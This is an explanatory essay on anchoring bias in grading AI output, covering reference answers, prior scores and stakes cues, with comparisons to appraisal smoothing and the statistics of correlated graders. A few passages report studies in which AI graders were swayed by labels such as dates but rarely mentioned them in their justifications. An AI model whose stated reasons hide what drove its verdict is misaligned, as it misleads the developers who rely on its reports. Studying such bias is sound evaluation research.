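# Anchoring in AI evaluation: how reference answers, earlier scores and stated expectations affect graders

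## What anchoring is and where graders meet it

Anchoring is the shift of a judgment towards a value the judge has already seen, by more than the information in that value justifies. Psychologists have studied it for half a century, mostly in people estimating quantities they don't know. It can also affect graders of AI output, because they rarely see that output on its own. They may also see a sample solution, the score an earlier version received, or a remark about what happens to systems that fail. Each of these is a possible anchor, meaning a value, answer or verdict that a grader sees before judging and that may pull the judgment towards it.

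People who design evaluations disagree about whether and when graders should see such information. Some would hide it, some would show it from the start, and some would show it only after the grader has recorded a first judgment.

### How graders grade

Developers use grades to compare AI systems, to choose which answers a system should learn from, to moderate content and to send weak drafts back for another attempt. AI graders, also called LLM judges, now do much of this work. They are language models prompted to score or classify another system's output. People still grade too, partly to check the AI graders. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) compared scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with human scores on two sets of a few thousand responses and found rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.64, where 1 would mean that the model and the humans put the responses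 in the same order. At that level of agreement, GPT-4.1's scores are useful but far from interchangeable with human scores.

Most grading uses one of three formats. In the first, the grader scores a single answer against a rubric, the written criteria that say what each score means. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical rubric, with a scale from 0 to 5 on which anything below 1 is unacceptable, 4 is the pass mark and 5 is excellent. In the second, the grader compares two answers and picks the better one. In the third, the grader marks an answer correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference answer, an answer supplied to the grader as correct or exemplary. Variants include rankings, written critiques and a plain verdict of safe or unsafe. The grader can be a person or a model in all of these formats.

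The grading format determines how an anchor's pull becomes visible. On a fine scale, a small pull can shift a grade by a few tenths. When a grader chooses between two answers, the same pull can reverse a close choice but won't change a clear one.

### One grading prompt and three ways in

The prompt that Li and colleagues adapted for their experiments is a good specimen of the rubric format. It has five parts, in this order:

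1. A task description. The grader must write feedback first and then give a whole number from 1 to 5.
2. A reference answer, with a label saying that it deserves a 5.
3. The rubric, with one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5.
4. The instruction that the evaluated system received.
5. The response to grade.

The reference answer in part 2 can act as an anchor. It is exactly what a grader needs to check a sum, but a reference short story is only one of many possible good ones, and a grader who marks down every story that differs from it is making a mistake. Li and colleagues began their work after encountering a similar problem by accident. While grading a financial advice assistant, they added a single sample answer worth 4 points to the prompt and saw the scores of other, unrelated answers change.

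A prior score, meaning a score or label from an earlier evaluation, has no slot in this template. It tends to reach the grader through the way the pipeline handles context. For example, if a system sends every draft scoring below 4 back for revision and has the new draft graded in the same context, the old score may still be there. Kapetanovic and colleagues reproduced this situation with a short block of metadata that gave the attempt number, a note that the text was a revision, and the prior score. In a real pipeline, that score describes the old draft rather than the new one the grader has to judge.

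Finally, an anchor can reach the grader through a sentence about what somebody expects or what is at stake. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) put such a sentence in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the task. One version stated that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, another that they would be decommissioned, and a third that models with high scores would be released to millions of users. Nothing else changed, and the grader still had to return a verdict of safe or unsafe, a score from 1 to 5 and a one-sentence reason. The experiments in *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) added similar cues, in the form of notes on provenance, date and social background, to prompts that asked the grader to choose between two texts.

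A sentence about decommissioning is an anchor only in a looser sense, because it hints at a verdict without giving a number or an answer. The psychology of anchoring developed around numbers, so it fits prior scores best and statements about stakes worst.

### The wheel of fortune

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They asked people to estimate various percentages, including the share of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to get a number between 0 and 100. Participants first said whether the true figure was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. For the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did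 not shrink the gap.

The anchoring index turns that gap into a number. It is the difference between the judgments under a high and a low anchor, divided by the difference between the anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor's value makes no difference, and an index of 1 means the judgment moves point for point with the anchor. Here, every ten points on the wheel moved the typical estimate by about three and a half. The index is calculated the same way for a grader. If answers receive an average score of 3.2 when shown with a prior score of 1, and 3.8 when shown with a prior score of 4, the index is (3.8 − 3.2) / (4 − 1), or 0.2.

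The meaning of such a figure depends on the anchors used, so Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), proposed a standard way to choose them. A separate calibration group estimates each quantity without seeing an anchor. The experimenter then uses the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for the other participants.

The unanchored group also helps detect effects that the index misses. If an answer scores 4.0 on its own and 3.5 next to a prior score of either 1 or 3, the index is zero, even though showing a prior score lowered the answer's score by half a point. The main measure used by Kapetanovic and colleagues is therefore more useful for grading. It is the average score with the metadata block minus the average score without it.

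Anchoring affects experts working in their own field as well as amateurs answering trivia questions. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which trial judges with an average of more than 15 years of experience read a rape case. The prosecutor, played by a computer science student, demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison. Judges given the high demand set sentences almost 8 months longer than those given the low one, an anchoring index of roughly 0.35. Estate agents pricing a house can be anchored too.

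Chapman and Johnson (2000), however, report in *Incorporating the Irrelevant* that an anchor works best when it could itself be the answer. In one study they cite, researchers asked one group of Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up some lakes, and another group whether they would pay $200. The $25 group guessed that the average resident would contribute $14, while the $200 group guessed $36 (an anchoring index of 0.13). The figure did not reliably change their guesses at the percentage of residents who would pay $100. A prior score is on the grader's own scale and could itself be the grader's answer, so judging by the human evidence, it is about as strong an anchor as one could design.

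### Why anchors pull, and what each explanation implies for remedies

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start at the anchor, move towards what seems right, and stop too soon. Someone who finds anything from 25 to 45 percent plausible will stop at 45 if the anchor is 65, and at 25 if it is 10. If this is right, anything that keeps people adjusting for longer should reduce anchoring, such as more time, more effort or better pay for accuracy.

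The main rival explanation is selective search, which psychologists call selective accessibility. On this account, comparing a thing with an anchor brings to mind the features they share. Chapman and Johnson (1999), in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*, give the example of pricing a bus trip. With a low anchor people picture hard plastic seats and diesel fumes, and with a high one they picture a luxury coach. A grader who sees a prior score of 2 would likewise look for faults and find some. On this account, more time doesn't help much, because the grader spends it on the same one-sided search. A prompt to look for evidence on the other side should help, and Chapman and Johnson found that it did. Asking people how the item differed from the anchor reduced anchoring, while asking how it resembled the anchor had no effect, presumably because they were already looking for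 similarities. The textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* recommends a similar remedy, which is to imagine an equally extreme anchor in the opposite direction.

Selective search also makes timing important. If the anchor skews which evidence comes to mind, corrections at the end come too late, and a grader would do better to finish looking for evidence before seeing the anchor.

Neither explanation has held up well. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, ran four preregistered studies with 898 people, some of them under time limits. Having less time did not increase anchoring; the pooled correlation was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. Selective search has done no better in replications. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, tested for its predicted effect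 in four experiments and tried another method in a fifth. They found no sign of it in any of the five, though anchoring itself was robust. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, gives some support to adjustment, or to plain noise in people's judgments, as the explanation. Röseler and colleagues still think some version of adjustment is the most promising explanation, provided that it lets people move back towards the anchor as well as away from it.

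Two other explanations are numeric priming and conversational inference. Numeric priming is the idea that any number fresh in the mind influences the next judgment. Conversational inference is the idea that people treat a number as a hint because they assume nobody would mention it without a reason. If so, anchoring would be a reasonable response to a misleading situation, and the remedy would be to tell people where the number came from. Mussweiler and colleagues objected that even openly random numbers have an effect. That objection looks weaker now, because *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect overall (a standardised difference of 0.825) but reduced or null effects for random numbers and for numbers that people merely happened to see.

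The evidence for the remedies is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the theories. Both large syntheses found less anchoring when experimenters used a debiasing technique, though the metastudy found little benefit from incentives. The theories were developed for people, and an AI grader may shift its scores for reasons that have no human counterpart. They still suggest remedies to try on an AI grader: asking it to reason longer, warning it about anchoring, having it search for contrary evidence, labeling the number honestly, or removing the anchor.

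### A shift is not yet an error

Psychologists like random anchors because any movement towards them is clearly a bias. A number from a wheel, for example, carries no information about the United Nations. Graders seldom get random anchors, because a reference answer is usually right and an earlier score usually reflects someone's reading of a response. It is therefore useful to ask separately whether the judgment shifted, whether the anchor was informative, and whether accuracy rose or fell.

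Suppose a panel of experts has studied an answer and decided it deserves a 4.0. A grader working alone gives it 3.0. The same grader gives it 3.6 after seeing a careful reviewer's earlier score of 4.5. The grade moves 0.6 towards the anchor, and the error falls from 1.0 to 0.4.

If the same 4.5 is attached to an answer that deserves a 2.5, the grader again gives 3.0 on its own and 3.6 after seeing the earlier score, but this time the shift increases its error from 0.5 to 1.1. The grader behaves the same way in both cases, so only comparing earlier scores with deserved scores over many answers can show whether the earlier scores track quality. How far a grader should move depends on how reliable the earlier score is compared with the grader's own reading.

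In Tversky and Kahneman's paper, one group of students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and another group had the same time to estimate the product in ascending order. The descending group, anchored by the larger numbers at the start, gave a median estimate of 2,250, compared with 512 for the ascending group. The correct answer is 40,320, so the group with the higher anchor was closer.

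Experiments on AI graders differ in which of the three questions they can answer. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random between 0 and just under the pass mark, so those scores carried no information. The 20 texts in their main experiment had no agreed correct score, so that experiment could measure shift but not accuracy. To measure accuracy, they used a separate set of 441 business messages that people had already labelled. Li and colleagues report, for the same responses, both how often a change to the prompt alters the score and how closely the resulting scores follow human ones. A reference answer that changes many scores and brings them closer to the human scores has corrected the grader.

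## The case for keeping graders blind

Blinding means withholding information that could steer a grader's judgment. The basic argument for it is that a second grade is worth having only if it is independent of the first. A developer pays for a second grade to learn something the first didn't reveal, but if the second grader has seen the first grade and drifted towards it, the second grade is partly a copy.

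Kapetanovic and colleagues found that irrelevant prior scores shift the scores of most AI graders they tested. They start from the premise that "each evaluation should stand on its own", and they call leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt "the direct safeguard" wherever the workflow permits it. Other remedies, such as a warning, leave the earlier score in the prompt and depend on the grader ignoring it.

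Property researchers have made the same proposal. Before a US lender grants a mortgage, an appraiser values the home, usually knowing the contract price that the buyer and seller have agreed. The lender bases the loan terms on the lower of the two figures, which protects the lender only if appraisers are willing to value homes below the contract price. In *Contract Price Confirmation Bias*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues (2016) compared two appraisals of each of several thousand homes and found higher values when the appraiser knew the contract price. Among other reforms, they suggested that appraisers should neither receive the contract price nor be allowed to use it, which would remove "a necessary element for confirmation bias".

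### What a shared anchor costs a panel

Averaging several graders helps because their errors partly cancel. One is too harsh on a given answer and another is too generous. Suppose each grader's error has variance s², and the errors of any two graders have correlation r. The variance of the mean of n graders is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², divided by n²:

[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

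Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the panel grows. Averaging five graders removes 80 percent of a single grader's variance if their errors are independent, leaving 0.2s², but only 40 percent if r is 0.5, leaving 0.6s². Adding a hundred more graders wouldn't help much, because at r = 0.5 the variance cannot fall below 0.5s².

The same formula gives an effective number of graders, n / (1 + (n − 1)r), which is the number of independent graders whose mean would be equally precise. Five graders with r = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent graders. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied a more general form of the problem and also found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

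A shared anchor raises r, the correlation between graders' errors, because the anchor's error enters every score. Suppose five graders and an earlier reviewer are equally reliable, each with an error variance of s² and errors independent of the others'. If the graders see the reviewer's score and each settles halfway between it and their own judgment, each grader's error variance falls to 0.5s². But half of that remaining variance comes from the earlier score, which all five share, so r rises to 0.5. The variance of the panel's mean is then 0.5s² × 0.6, or 0.3s², compared with 0.2s² if the graders had been blind.

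So the earlier score has made each grader more accurate but the panel's average less accurate. This is a strong argument for blinding because it doesn't assume that anybody made a mistake. Two equally reliable readings deserve equal weight, so each grader used the earlier score correctly, and in the strict sense nobody was anchored. The average got worse because all five graders sensibly adjusted toward the same earlier score, and the developer then averaged their results as if they were separate opinions. If the graders give the earlier score more weight than it deserves, or if that score is worthless, the panel does even worse.

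AI graders tend to make the same errors even when nobody shows them an anchor, so they have less independence to lose than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built ten graders by running five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The graders' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders. Three much stronger models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.41 independent graders, even though they came from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found them equivalent to about 2.2 independent graders. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

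Treating such votes as independent can change an evaluation's conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew sets of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the preferred answers had won significantly more votes. The difference was significant in 79 percent of the sets when the test counted every vote separately, but in only 52 percent when it counted each pair once.

These results also show the limits of blinding. None of these graders saw a shared anchor, so their common errors must have come from elsewhere, and hiding prior scores would not remove them. Blinding helps especially little when the second grader is nearly the same model as the first. Hossain and colleagues trained two graders from one Qwen model, changing only the random seed, and adding the second to a panel increased the panel's effective size by just 0.11 graders.

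The value of an opinion depends on the grader's accuracy as well as on independence. The three strong models were right on 93.3 percent of pairs by majority vote, while a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak models, equivalent to 3.83 independent graders, was right on 91.5 percent. A second opinion can therefore be worth having even if it is not fully independent, and a partly dependent opinion from an excellent grader can be worth more than an independent one from a poor grader. The formula supports only the claim that, for graders of a given accuracy, correlated errors make each extra opinion less valuable.

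### Counting the first opinion twice

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) give an everyday example of double counting. Your friend Alex thinks there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow, and then your friend Jessie tells you the same. Jessie seems to corroborate Alex, but both heard the same radio forecast, so if you treat them as two separate sources, you count the forecast twice.

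When a developer averages two grades and the second grader has seen the first, the first grade can count for more than half of the average. Suppose the first grader gives an answer a 2, and the second, working blind, would give it a 4. The average is 3. If the second grader sees the 2 and moves halfway towards it, the second grade becomes 3 and the average falls to 2.5. The first opinion now has 75 percent of the weight, rather than the 50 percent the developer assumes. In general, if a fraction w of the second score comes from the first, the first carries (1 + w)/2 of the average, which is 60 percent when w is only 0.2.

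A pipeline that passes each score to the next grader makes this worse. If a third grader sees the second score and also moves halfway towards it, the first grader's opinion still has 58 percent of the weight in the average of all three scores, when it should have a third.

Kahneman noticed something similar in his own marking. Bertram (2012), in *Evaluating students*, quotes his account of reading all of a student's exam essays in a row. If the first essay was good, he gave the student the benefit of the doubt on anything vague in the next. He had told students that the two essays counted equally, and he realized that this wasn't true. He switched to marking every student's answer to one question before starting on the next question. His marks for the same student now often disagreed, which revealed uncertainty that the old method had hidden. He was less comfortable and less confident in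 his marks, but he still thought the new method was better because it "decorrelates error".

Some readers of Bertram's post objected that a student who writes a good first essay probably knows the material, so it is rational to expect a good second one. Another reader replied that someone betting on a basketball player's next shot should take the last one into account, but a referee shouldn't award two points for a near miss because the player scored a minute ago. Supporters of blinding see the grader as the referee. People who use the grades to predict how a system will perform can still take earlier results into account.

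### Why agreement and explanations don't reveal the pull

Developers can't detect an anchor's influence by checking whether graders agree, because a shared anchor increases agreement. In the example of the five graders who each moved halfway to an earlier score, the standard deviation of their scores falls from s to 0.5s, but the typical error of their mean rises from about 0.45s to 0.55s. A developer who picked the more consistent panel would pick the less accurate one. If the graders copied the anchor, they would agree perfectly whether or not it was right.

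*Judgment under Uncertainty* describes the corresponding human mistake, which Tversky and Kahneman call the illusion of validity. People predict a student's final grade average more confidently from a first-year record of all Bs than from a mix of As and Cs. But information often looks consistent because it is redundant. This redundancy makes people more confident, even though their predictions are less accurate than they would be with the same amount of independent information.

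Agreement among AI graders is already weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same verdict, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas the rate would have been about 0.02 percent if their errors had been independent. A shared anchor can also lead graders to the same wrong verdict.

Asking graders whether the anchor influenced them doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), AI graders compared two responses with made-up labels, such as a date of 2025 on one and 1950 on the other, and favored the response with the newer date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* reports similar experiments in which the graders' written justifications rarely mentioned the label as a reason, even when it changed verdicts sharply. This evidence is indirect, because a date is not a prior score and graders might be more likely to mention a score.

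Another reason to distrust these reports is that a grader who sees the anchor first has no blind judgment to compare with its final one. Even an honest grader would have to guess what score it would have given without the anchor. Human experts face the same difficulty. In the repeat-appraisal study, appraisers who knew the contract price chose and weighted comparable sales differently, so the price could influence the valuation through ordinary professional choices. If neither the grader nor the developer knows how much the anchor changed the score, nobody can correct for it afterwards.

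### The objection that blinding wastes information

Many appraisers think withholding the contract would make them worse at their job. Sacramento Appraisal Blog's *does knowing the contract price give the appraiser a target value* (2015) points out that a contract may list repairs, credits to the buyer or furniture included in the sale, which can all affect the price. Fannie Mae, the mortgage company that employed three of the repeat-appraisal study's four authors, had a form that required appraisers to analyze the contract or explain why they couldn't. The price is informative too. Working RE's *The Charges Against Us* calls a signed contract "an excellent sign" of what the buyer and seller think the home is worth.

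The same objection applies to grading, since an earlier score can be informative. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that seeing earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy. Because the earlier scores in their study were random, their result can't show how much a developer would lose by hiding informative ones.

Supporters of blinding reply that the earlier score can still be used. The grader judges without seeing it, and someone else then openly combines it with the new grade. Rickard's *Reducing Errors in Decision-Making* summarizes similar advice from *Noise*, a book by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, which is to keep professionals from seeing information that they don't need and that could bias them, and to collect independent judgments before aggregating them. ActiveRain's *Contract Bias in Appraisals*, a post by a former colleague of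 two of the repeat-appraisal authors, proposes a similar division of labor for mortgages, in which the appraiser would only value the home and the underwriter would analyze the contract.

This reply is very strong for scores. If the five graders in the earlier example work blind and the developer then averages their scores with the earlier reviewer's, the variance of the average is s²/6, or about 0.17s². That is lower than the variance from either showing them the score (0.3s²) or discarding it (0.2s²). The developer can also choose the weights, and the standard method is to weight each score by the inverse of its error variance, so a reviewer with a quarter of a blind grader's variance counts as much as four blind graders. If the developer later learns that the reviewer had read the wrong draft, they can drop that score and recalculate, which they couldn't do cleanly if it had already influenced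 the five other grades.

Combining scores openly works much worse when the graders already share their errors. Kohli tried several established ways of weighting nine models' votes. The stable methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. Since weighting the votes afterward did little to make up for the missing independence, this is a reason to protect graders' independence before grading starts.

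The reply also works better for verdicts than for facts. A developer can average two scores, but a lender can't average a valuation with the seller's promise to replace the roof, so the appraiser needs to know about the promise while valuing the house. The supporters' wording leaves room for this, since Kapetanovic and colleagues want to exclude *irrelevant* metadata, and *Noise* warns against information that professionals *don't need*. The most defensible version of the position is therefore to hide other people's verdicts and show the facts. An appraiser could receive the list of repairs and credits with the price blacked out, and an AI grader could be told that a draft is a revision but not what the previous draft scored.

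Deciding whether to show graders a reference answer is harder. Many reference answers mix facts the grader needs with someone's opinion of what a good answer looks like, and a developer can't always remove the opinion and keep the facts.

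## The case for showing references and earlier scores

People who want graders to see references and earlier scores regard both as evidence. A reference answer may contain facts that the grader doesn't know, and a competent reviewer's score is a second opinion on the same work. A grader who ignores them has less information, so the grades are noisier.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* that reference answers help AI graders by filling gaps in their knowledge. A grader that doesn't know when a treaty was signed can't work out the date by reasoning, but it can find it in the reference. When eleven weaker models were given reference answers written by GPT-4o, their agreement with human preferences rose from 72.3 to 79.1 percent. Adding the reference to the prompt helped only a little by itself, so they also instruct the grader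 to check each answer's facts against it.

The eleven graders also agreed with one another more often, 81.4 percent of the time instead of 76.6. Accuracy rose too, which matters because a shared anchor can make graders agree more without making them more accurate. If the graders' errors were independent, the gain in accuracy alone would raise agreement by more than 4.8 points, so copying the reference's mistakes isn't needed to explain the increase.

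Even researchers who study the harm references can do rely on them. To create a trusted set of scores to measure their graders against, Li and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a full-mark reference answer, had it score each response three times and took the majority score.

US property appraisers have a professional duty to look at the purchase contract. *Purchase Contracts in Appraisal Reports* quotes Standards Rule 1-5(a) of the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP), the national standards for their work. The rule requires anyone estimating a property's market value to "analyze all agreements of sale, options, and listings of the subject property" that are current on the appraisal date, if that information is available in the normal course of business.

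The rule is still in force. The current edition of The Appraisal Foundation's *USPAP* dates from 2024, and the Appraisal Standards Board's *Summary of Actions for 2024 USPAP* (2023) lists only one change to Rule 1-5, in part (b). Working RE's *Five USPAP Myths Dispelled in 2024 USPAP* explains that part (b) covers the property's sales over the previous three years and now also covers other transfers. An appraiser therefore has to study both the newly agreed price and the earlier sale prices. Fannie Mae's guide, as quoted by Sacramento Appraisal Blog, also made lenders responsible for getting the complete signed contract to the appraiser.

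### How much weight an earlier score deserves

USPAP requires appraisers to analyze the contract but doesn't require them to agree with it. This rule doesn't settle how far a judge should move towards an earlier figure, but there is a standard answer for scores.

Call the answer's true quality q. The grader's own reading is q plus an error with variance g, and the prior score is q plus an error with variance p. Assume that both errors average zero and are independent of each other. Assume also that the grader starts with a flat prior, which means that every quality level seems equally likely before any evidence comes in. If the grader gives the prior score a weight of w and their own reading the remaining 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

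(1 − w)²g + w²p

This is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, so −2(1 − w)g + 2wp = 0, which gives

w = g / (g + p)

In words, the prior score's weight is the grader's error variance divided by the sum of the two error variances.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 for the grader and 0.6 for the prior score. The variances are 0.64 and 0.36, so w, the weight on the prior score, is 0.64. If the grader's own reading is 4.2 and the prior score is 3.0, the best estimate is 0.36 × 4.2 + 0.64 × 3.0, or 3.43. Combining the two reduces the grader's typical error from 0.8 to 0.48.

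A grader who follows this rule is not anchored, yet has an anchoring index of 0.64, far above the 0.36 from the wheel of fortune experiment.

The grader doesn't have to find the best weight exactly, because any weight below twice the best one gives a smaller error than ignoring the prior score. In this example, even copying the 3.0 would be more accurate than grading blind, since the reviewer's typical error is 0.6 and the grader's is 0.8.

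Suppose the author has revised the work since the first review, and that revisions change quality by an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. As a measure of the new draft's quality, the old score has an error variance of 0.36 + 1 = 1.36. Its best weight falls to 0.64 / (0.64 + 1.36) = 0.32, and the best estimate becomes 3.82. A grader who overlooks the revision and keeps the weight at 0.64 uses twice the best weight, and so does no better than a blind grader. If revisions usually improve a draft by half a point, graders should add half a point to the old score before combining it with their own.

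Supporters of blinding can accept this arithmetic and have someone else apply it after the grader has finished. The best reply is that the right weight for an earlier score differs between answers, and the grader is often the person who can see why. If the earlier reviewer took off two points for a missing calculation and the new draft includes it, the old score deserves very little weight. Someone combining two bare numbers would miss that. But the grader would miss it too without the reviewer's comments, so this is a better argument for showing a full review than for showing a score alone.

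### Appraisers who lean on their last appraisal

Economists have studied the same problem in commercial property, where appraisers value the same building repeatedly. Appraised values tend to move later and less than sale prices, which researchers call appraisal smoothing. In *Price Formation and the Appraisal Function in Real Estate Markets*, Quan and Quigley (1991) argued that a perfectly rational appraiser would produce this smoothing, even though it looks like a failure to keep up with the market.

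In their model, buyers and sellers trade rarely, know little and find searching costly. The price of any one deal is therefore a noisy signal of what the property is worth. Appraisers have seen many deals, and their job is to extract the signal from the noise. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2009), in *Appraisal Smoothing and Appraisers' Partial Adjustment Behavior*, set out the steps:

1. The true market value follows a random walk, so each period's value is the last one plus an unpredictable change.
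2. Nobody observes that value. The appraiser sees transaction prices, which equal the true value plus noise.
3. The new appraisal is K times the new price evidence plus (1 − K) times the previous appraisal.

Baum, Crosby and colleagues (2002), in *Appraiser behaviour and appraisal smoothing*, explain that an appraiser should give the old value more weight when the market has moved little since the last appraisal and the comparable sales are unreliable. A grader scoring a revised draft faces a similar problem. The previous appraisal corresponds to the prior score, the market's movement to the revision, and the new sales to the grader's own reading. Baum and colleagues conclude from the model that using the previous appraisal tends to improve the current one, provided the appraiser knows about it.

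This accuracy comes with a lag. Chen and colleagues estimated K at 0.63 from 94 reappraisals of buildings owned by Taiwanese property funds, and the other estimates they collected range from 0.48 to 0.88. Suppose a building's value jumps from $100 million to $120 million and stays there. If K is 0.63 and sales reflect the new value perfectly, the next three appraisals are $112.6 million, $117.3 million and $119.0 million.

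It is less clear whether real appraisers weigh evidence this way. Clayton, Geltner and Hamilton (2001), in *Smoothing in Commercial Property Valuations*, found that the lag varied with the quantity and quality of recent sales information, as the model predicts. They also found that appraisers who valued the same property twice in a row lagged more than first-time appraisers. They attributed this to anchoring and advised investment managers to rotate appraisal firms. But a first-time appraiser may not know the earlier value, and would then lag less even if everyone weighed their evidence perfectly, so the extra lag alone doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

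Exact copies are harder to reconcile with the model, because an average of the old value and fresh evidence would hardly ever equal the old value. In the Taiwanese data, 136 of 206 quarterly reappraisals repeated the previous value. The appraisers believed the value hadn't changed enough to need a new figure.

The same thing happens with contract prices. Calem, Lambie-Hanson and Nakamura (2015), in *Information Losses in Home Purchase Appraisals*, extended Quan and Quigley's approach to home purchases by treating the contract price as further evidence. They note that an independent appraisal should rarely equal the contract price exactly. In their US data, about half of appraisals matched the contract price or exceeded it by less than 1 percent, and fewer than a tenth were below it.

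Sensible weighting can't easily explain this pattern. A weighted average of two numbers lies between them, so if comparable sales point to a value below the contract price, the appraisal should also be below it, unless the appraiser gives the comparables no weight. Giving the contract more weight shrinks the shortfall but doesn't remove it. Cho and Megbolugbe had already found that appraisals looked inconsistent with a weighted average, because in most cases appraisers departed from the price only when the gap was large.

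Sacramento Appraisal Blog defends a different rule, under which an appraiser may adopt the contract price if it falls within the range that comparable sales support. This is a reasonable way to choose among defensible figures, but it ignores any evidence from the comparables about where in the range the value lies. Calem and colleagues blame the lending rules, which can make a low appraisal costly for everyone involved in the sale.

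### Good appraisals can make a bad index

Investors also average appraisals into indices that track the whole property market, and the lag does more damage in those indices. Crosby and Devaney (2019), in *Appraisal-based indices*, point out that averaging doesn't remove the error because the appraisals share it. The same applies to an anchor shared by a grading panel.

Geltner and Ling (2006), in *Considerations in the Design & Construction of Investment Real Estate Research Indices*, give an example in which one comparable building sells each period, its price typically misses the true value by 10 percent, and the market typically moves by 2.5 percent per period. An appraiser who used only the latest sale would typically be off by 10 percent. Averaging the latest seven sales cuts the typical error to 5.1 percent, the lowest a simple average can achieve, although those sales are three periods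 old on average.

Suppose an index combines 35 times as much data. If it averages appraisals made this way, the random error shrinks to 0.6 percent, but the lag still contributes 3.4 percent, for a total of about 3.5 percent. An index that used only the latest sales would have a random error of 1.7 percent and no lag, so the appraisal method roughly doubles the error of the index, even though it nearly halves the error of a single appraisal.

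In practice, US returns calculated from appraisals trail those calculated from transactions by roughly two to four quarters when the market turns, according to Fisher (2026) in *Beyond the Three Approaches*. Crosby and Devaney describe a study of more than 7,000 US properties sold between 1984 and 2010. Sale prices averaged 3.9 percent above the preceding appraisals, but were below them in the falling market of 2008 and 2009.

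Appraisers' caution is only one cause of smoothing. For years the main US index also carried forward old values for buildings that nobody had reappraised. Lai and Wang (1998) dissented from the theory, arguing that the smoothing result depends on restrictive assumptions and that appraisal data can even show more variance than true returns.

A developer who tracks an AI system from version to version faces the same risk. Suppose a new version's answers are all one point better than the old version's, and a grader who sees the old scores gives them a weight of 0.32. The new scores will rise by only 0.68 on average. Grading a thousand more answers won't recover the missing 0.32, because the old scores pull every grade down. That weight may be the best one for scoring a single answer, but the developer wanted to measure the average change.

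### What a grader can check

The case for showing an earlier score therefore depends on whether the score is informative, whether anyone knows how large its errors are, and whether somebody will use it again.

A grader can partly check whether the earlier score is informative by seeing whether it comes with reasons that fit the current draft. With a reference answer, they can sometimes verify the arithmetic or a quotation. An implausibly large difference between the two readings is also a warning. In the example with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6, that difference has a standard deviation of 1, so a gap of 1.2 is ordinary, while a gap of 3 suggests that the earlier score belongs to another draft or another rubric.

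But a plausible score can still be worthless. Kapetanovic and colleagues inserted random scores, which deserved no weight. They looked like real scores, and a grader with a single draft to judge had no way to tell the difference.

An AI grader that starts fresh with each answer has no record of its own errors or the earlier reviewer's. The developer should therefore measure both error rates by comparing many past scores with trusted ones, and could include the results in the grader's prompt.

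The developer also needs to know whether the two graders tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors in the first example have a correlation of 0.5, a little less than Hossain and colleagues found among three strong models. A grader who still gives the prior score a weight of 0.64 then has a typical error of 0.58 instead of 0.48. That is barely better than using the prior score alone, which has a typical error of 0.6.

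Graders usually don't see what happens to their scores, so they can't check whether the scores are re-used later or guard against double counting.

A mortgage appraiser, unusually, knows in advance that the contract price will be used again, because the lender will take the lower of the appraisal and the contract price. Suppose comparable sales point to $280,000, the contract price is $300,000, and both are equally reliable. The appraiser's best estimate is $290,000. But if the appraiser reports that figure, the lender bases the loan on $290,000 instead of $280,000, and the contract price has weakened the appraisal that was meant to check it.

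Hiding the contract wouldn't fully solve this, because the lender's rule of using the lower figure is also biased. Calem and colleagues show that if the appraisal and the contract price are both right on average, the lower of the two is too low on average, by about 0.4 times the standard deviation of the gap between them. Ideally, they write, the lender would combine the two figures, weighting each by how informative it is.

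## The case for judging first and disclosing later

In staged disclosure, the grader records a judgment before seeing the reference, score or context, then logs any change after seeing it. A mortgage appraiser could do the same by valuing a home from comparable sales and recording that figure before opening the purchase contract. The appraiser would still analyze the contract, as USPAP requires, and the lender would have a valuation that the contract price had not influenced.

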